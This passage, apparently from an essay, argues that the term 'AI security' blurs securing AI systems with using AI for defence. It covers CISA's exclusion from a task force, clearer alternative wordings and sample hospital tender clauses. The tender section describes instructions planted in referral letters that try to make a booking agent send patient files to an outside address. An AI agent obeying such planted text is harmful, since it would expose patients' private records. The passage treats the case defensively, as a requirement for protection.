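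A more plausible reason the White House left CISA out is that the agency was weakened. It had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). By November it had lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and had cut back its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). These problems don't prove why the White House left CISA out, but they could explain the decision without a misunderstanding over two words.

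The wording may still confuse people who follow the story. In June, IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) described Executive Order 14409 as an order "on AI security" and reported that CISA had to expand programs for AI-enabled defensive tools. That story was about using AI to defend federal systems, while the task force's cybersecurity work seems to be mainly about threats from AI. CISA could continue with its June assignment without a seat on the task force. But a reader who saw both stories could think the White House had given CISA responsibility for AI security in June and taken it away by October.

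### How much harm the confusion does

Pearcy makes the most direct claim that the ambiguity is harmful. Pearcy writes that many organizations buy AI-based defenses, assume that these also cover the risks to their own AI systems, and discover the gap too late. Pearcy doesn't say how many organizations do this or name an example, and HiddenLayer has an interest in convincing customers that they have such a gap.

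The claim also combines a gap in protection with an explanation for it. An organization may well have a good network monitor and an unprotected model, but this doesn't show that the words "AI security" misled it. It may have decided that a ransomware attack was more likely than a poisoned scan, or run out of money after paying for the monitor. Its managers may never have heard of data poisoning, in which case a clearer term would not have led them to look for protection against it. The figure of 24% for secured generative AI projects has the same limitation, since it measures how many projects are secured, not why the rest aren't.

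Gekker and colleagues' agenda draws on expert interviews and a workshop. These can show that specialists find the vocabulary troublesome, but not how often anyone buys the wrong product. The argument that the ambiguity does harm is therefore based on plausible examples, without a measurement of how often the harm occurs or how serious it is.

An experiment could test whether the term "AI security" misleads buyers. Researchers might give 400 purchasing managers the same description of a hospital with a diagnostic model and a network tool. Half would see a $150,000 budget line labeled "AI security", and half would see the same line labeled "AI-based network monitoring". All would then say whether the money protected the diagnostic model. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second wrongly said yes, the wording would account for the difference of 25 percentage points. The researchers would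 still need to look at real purchases, because a manager at work can ask a colleague or call the vendor.

#### Why context usually settles it

Buyers probably catch most of these mistakes before signing a contract. Specialists tend to name their subfield, such as backdoors or detection. IBM makes clear in the first sentence of its page which meaning it intends. A hospital that asked for a demonstration and saw a screen of network alerts would realize within minutes that the product did not protect its X-ray model.

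The broad use can even be helpful. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide to federal agencies, includes the Treasury office responsible for financial-sector cybersecurity. That office shares information about threats and coordinates responses to incidents at financial firms, and it has also coordinated a Treasury group that oversees AI. A guide limited to the protection of AI systems might have left the office out, which would have made it less useful to a reader looking for everyone in government involved in the subject.

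But context only helps people who have it, and statistics, certificates and budget lines often appear without it. People ask for clarification only when they notice that a phrase is unclear. A network vendor and a hospital's AI team could email about "AI security" for weeks before noticing that they meant different things. The ambiguity probably wastes much time and occasionally leaves something unprotected. It seems unlikely to be a major cause of poor security, since organizations have many other reasons for neglecting security. But the remedy takes little effort, so even a small harm is enough to justify it.

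### Clearer wordings

Writers have several alternatives to choose from. Most of them restore the link between the two nouns that "AI security" leaves out.

| Wording | Sense | Example of use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of AI | Security of AI | Title of the UK government's 2025 code of practice | Which part of the AI system needs protecting |
| Security for AI | Security of AI | HiddenLayer | Whether accidents count as well as attacks |
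| AI for security | Security with AI | ENISA's longer "AI to support cybersecurity" | Whether "security" means networks, buildings or nations |
| AI-assisted security | Security with AI | CompTIA's exam | What the AI helps to protect |
| AI-enabled cyber defense | Security with AI | "AI-enabled defensive tools" in the June 2026 order | Whether the defended systems include AI systems |
| Security AI | Security with AI | IBM's account of its breach-cost results | Little, but it is easy to reverse |

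"Security for AI" and "AI for security" are each clear when read slowly, but they use the same three words in a different order. A tired reader can confuse them, and a keyword search that ignores word order can't distinguish them. "Security AI" has the same weakness, as Badman and Kosinski's page shows.

"Cyber security of AI" is harder to reverse by accident, and the word "cyber" makes clear that the subject is computer security rather than, for example, AI's effect on jobs. The phrase suits a code of practice about attacks, but it would be a poor title for a policy that also covered accidents, such as an agent canceling appointments by mistake. People who use "AI security" for both would have to narrow their meaning to adopt it.

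"AI-enabled cyber defense" is probably the clearest name for security with AI, because "enabled" makes AI the means and "cyber defense" gives the purpose. Writers can also use "AI-enabled attacks" to name one part of security from AI. The main drawback of "AI-enabled cyber defense" is its length. CompTIA's "AI-assisted security" is shorter but could suggest that a person is always in charge, which isn't true of a tool that disconnects machines by itself.

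A plain phrase with a verb, such as "protecting AI systems", works at least as well for security of AI as any of the proposed labels. CompTIA and Palo Alto Networks both use a close equivalent, "securing AI systems". If "AI-enabled cyber defense" is used for the other meaning, readers are unlikely to confuse the two.

None of these wordings has replaced "AI security". Journalists still used the term when writing about the task force and the June order, and even HiddenLayer had trouble keeping to the distinction it proposed. The shorter term fits headlines better, and English speakers will probably go on using it. Writers can keep it in a title if they explain its meaning in the first sentence, as IBM does.

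Even a better label, such as "security for AI", doesn't identify the system being protected, so the buyer has to name it when money is involved. From the label alone, the hospital's board would know that the money will protect AI, but not whether it will protect the diagnostic model, the booking agent or both. At a company that develops models, the phrase could refer to guarding the model weights or to stopping prompt injection, and some practitioners already worry that the first draws attention away from the second.

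### Rewriting a line in a tender

Suppose the hospital publishes a tender, a document inviting companies to bid for a contract, with this requirement:

> The supplier shall provide an AI security solution that detects and responds to threats in real time.

One company offers a filter that checks referral letters for hidden instructions before the booking agent reads them, for $90,000. Another offers a network monitor based on a trained model, for $140,000. Both can truthfully claim to meet the requirement. If the hospital chooses the cheaper bid, it will buy the filter, even if whoever wrote the requirement wanted to catch intruders on the network. The rejected company might also complain that the hospital had compared two different kinds of product on price.

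If the hospital wants to protect its booking agent, it could write:

> The supplier shall protect the hospital's booking agent against instructions planted in referral letters. The hospital will run a trial with 500 such letters. The agent must not send a patient file to an outside address in response to any of them.

Only the first company could meet this requirement with the product it offered. It would probably need to add to its filter, for example by blocking the agent from opening patient files while it reads a stranger's letter. Even if none of 500 independent attempts succeeds, the hospital can only be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 3/500, or 0.6%, of the time. Attackers who invent a new kind of letter could succeed more often.

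If the hospital wants to find intruders, it could write:

> The supplier must monitor the hospital's servers, office computers and connected medical devices for signs of intrusion. In a 30-day trial, the software must detect at least 18 of 20 simulated intrusions and raise no more than 50 false alarms a day.

This would rule out the letter filter, which never receives the network traffic. The limit on false alarms would also rule out a monitor that catches all 20 intrusions by flagging everything.

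The hospital loses nothing by leaving AI out of the new line, because a monitor that follows fixed rules would be acceptable if it passed the trial. Requiring a trained model would only exclude products that might work as well. The booking agent's requirement does have to mention AI, because the agent is what the hospital is paying to protect. Buyers can check their own drafts by deleting "AI", and if they still want the same product, they are buying security with AI.

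If the winning monitor uses a trained model, the hospital needs one more sentence in the contract, which could require the supplier to run Barreno and colleagues' test with known intrusions after each round of training and report any that the model no longer detects. This would give the monitor itself some protection, which the hospital's original request for "AI security" might or might not have included.
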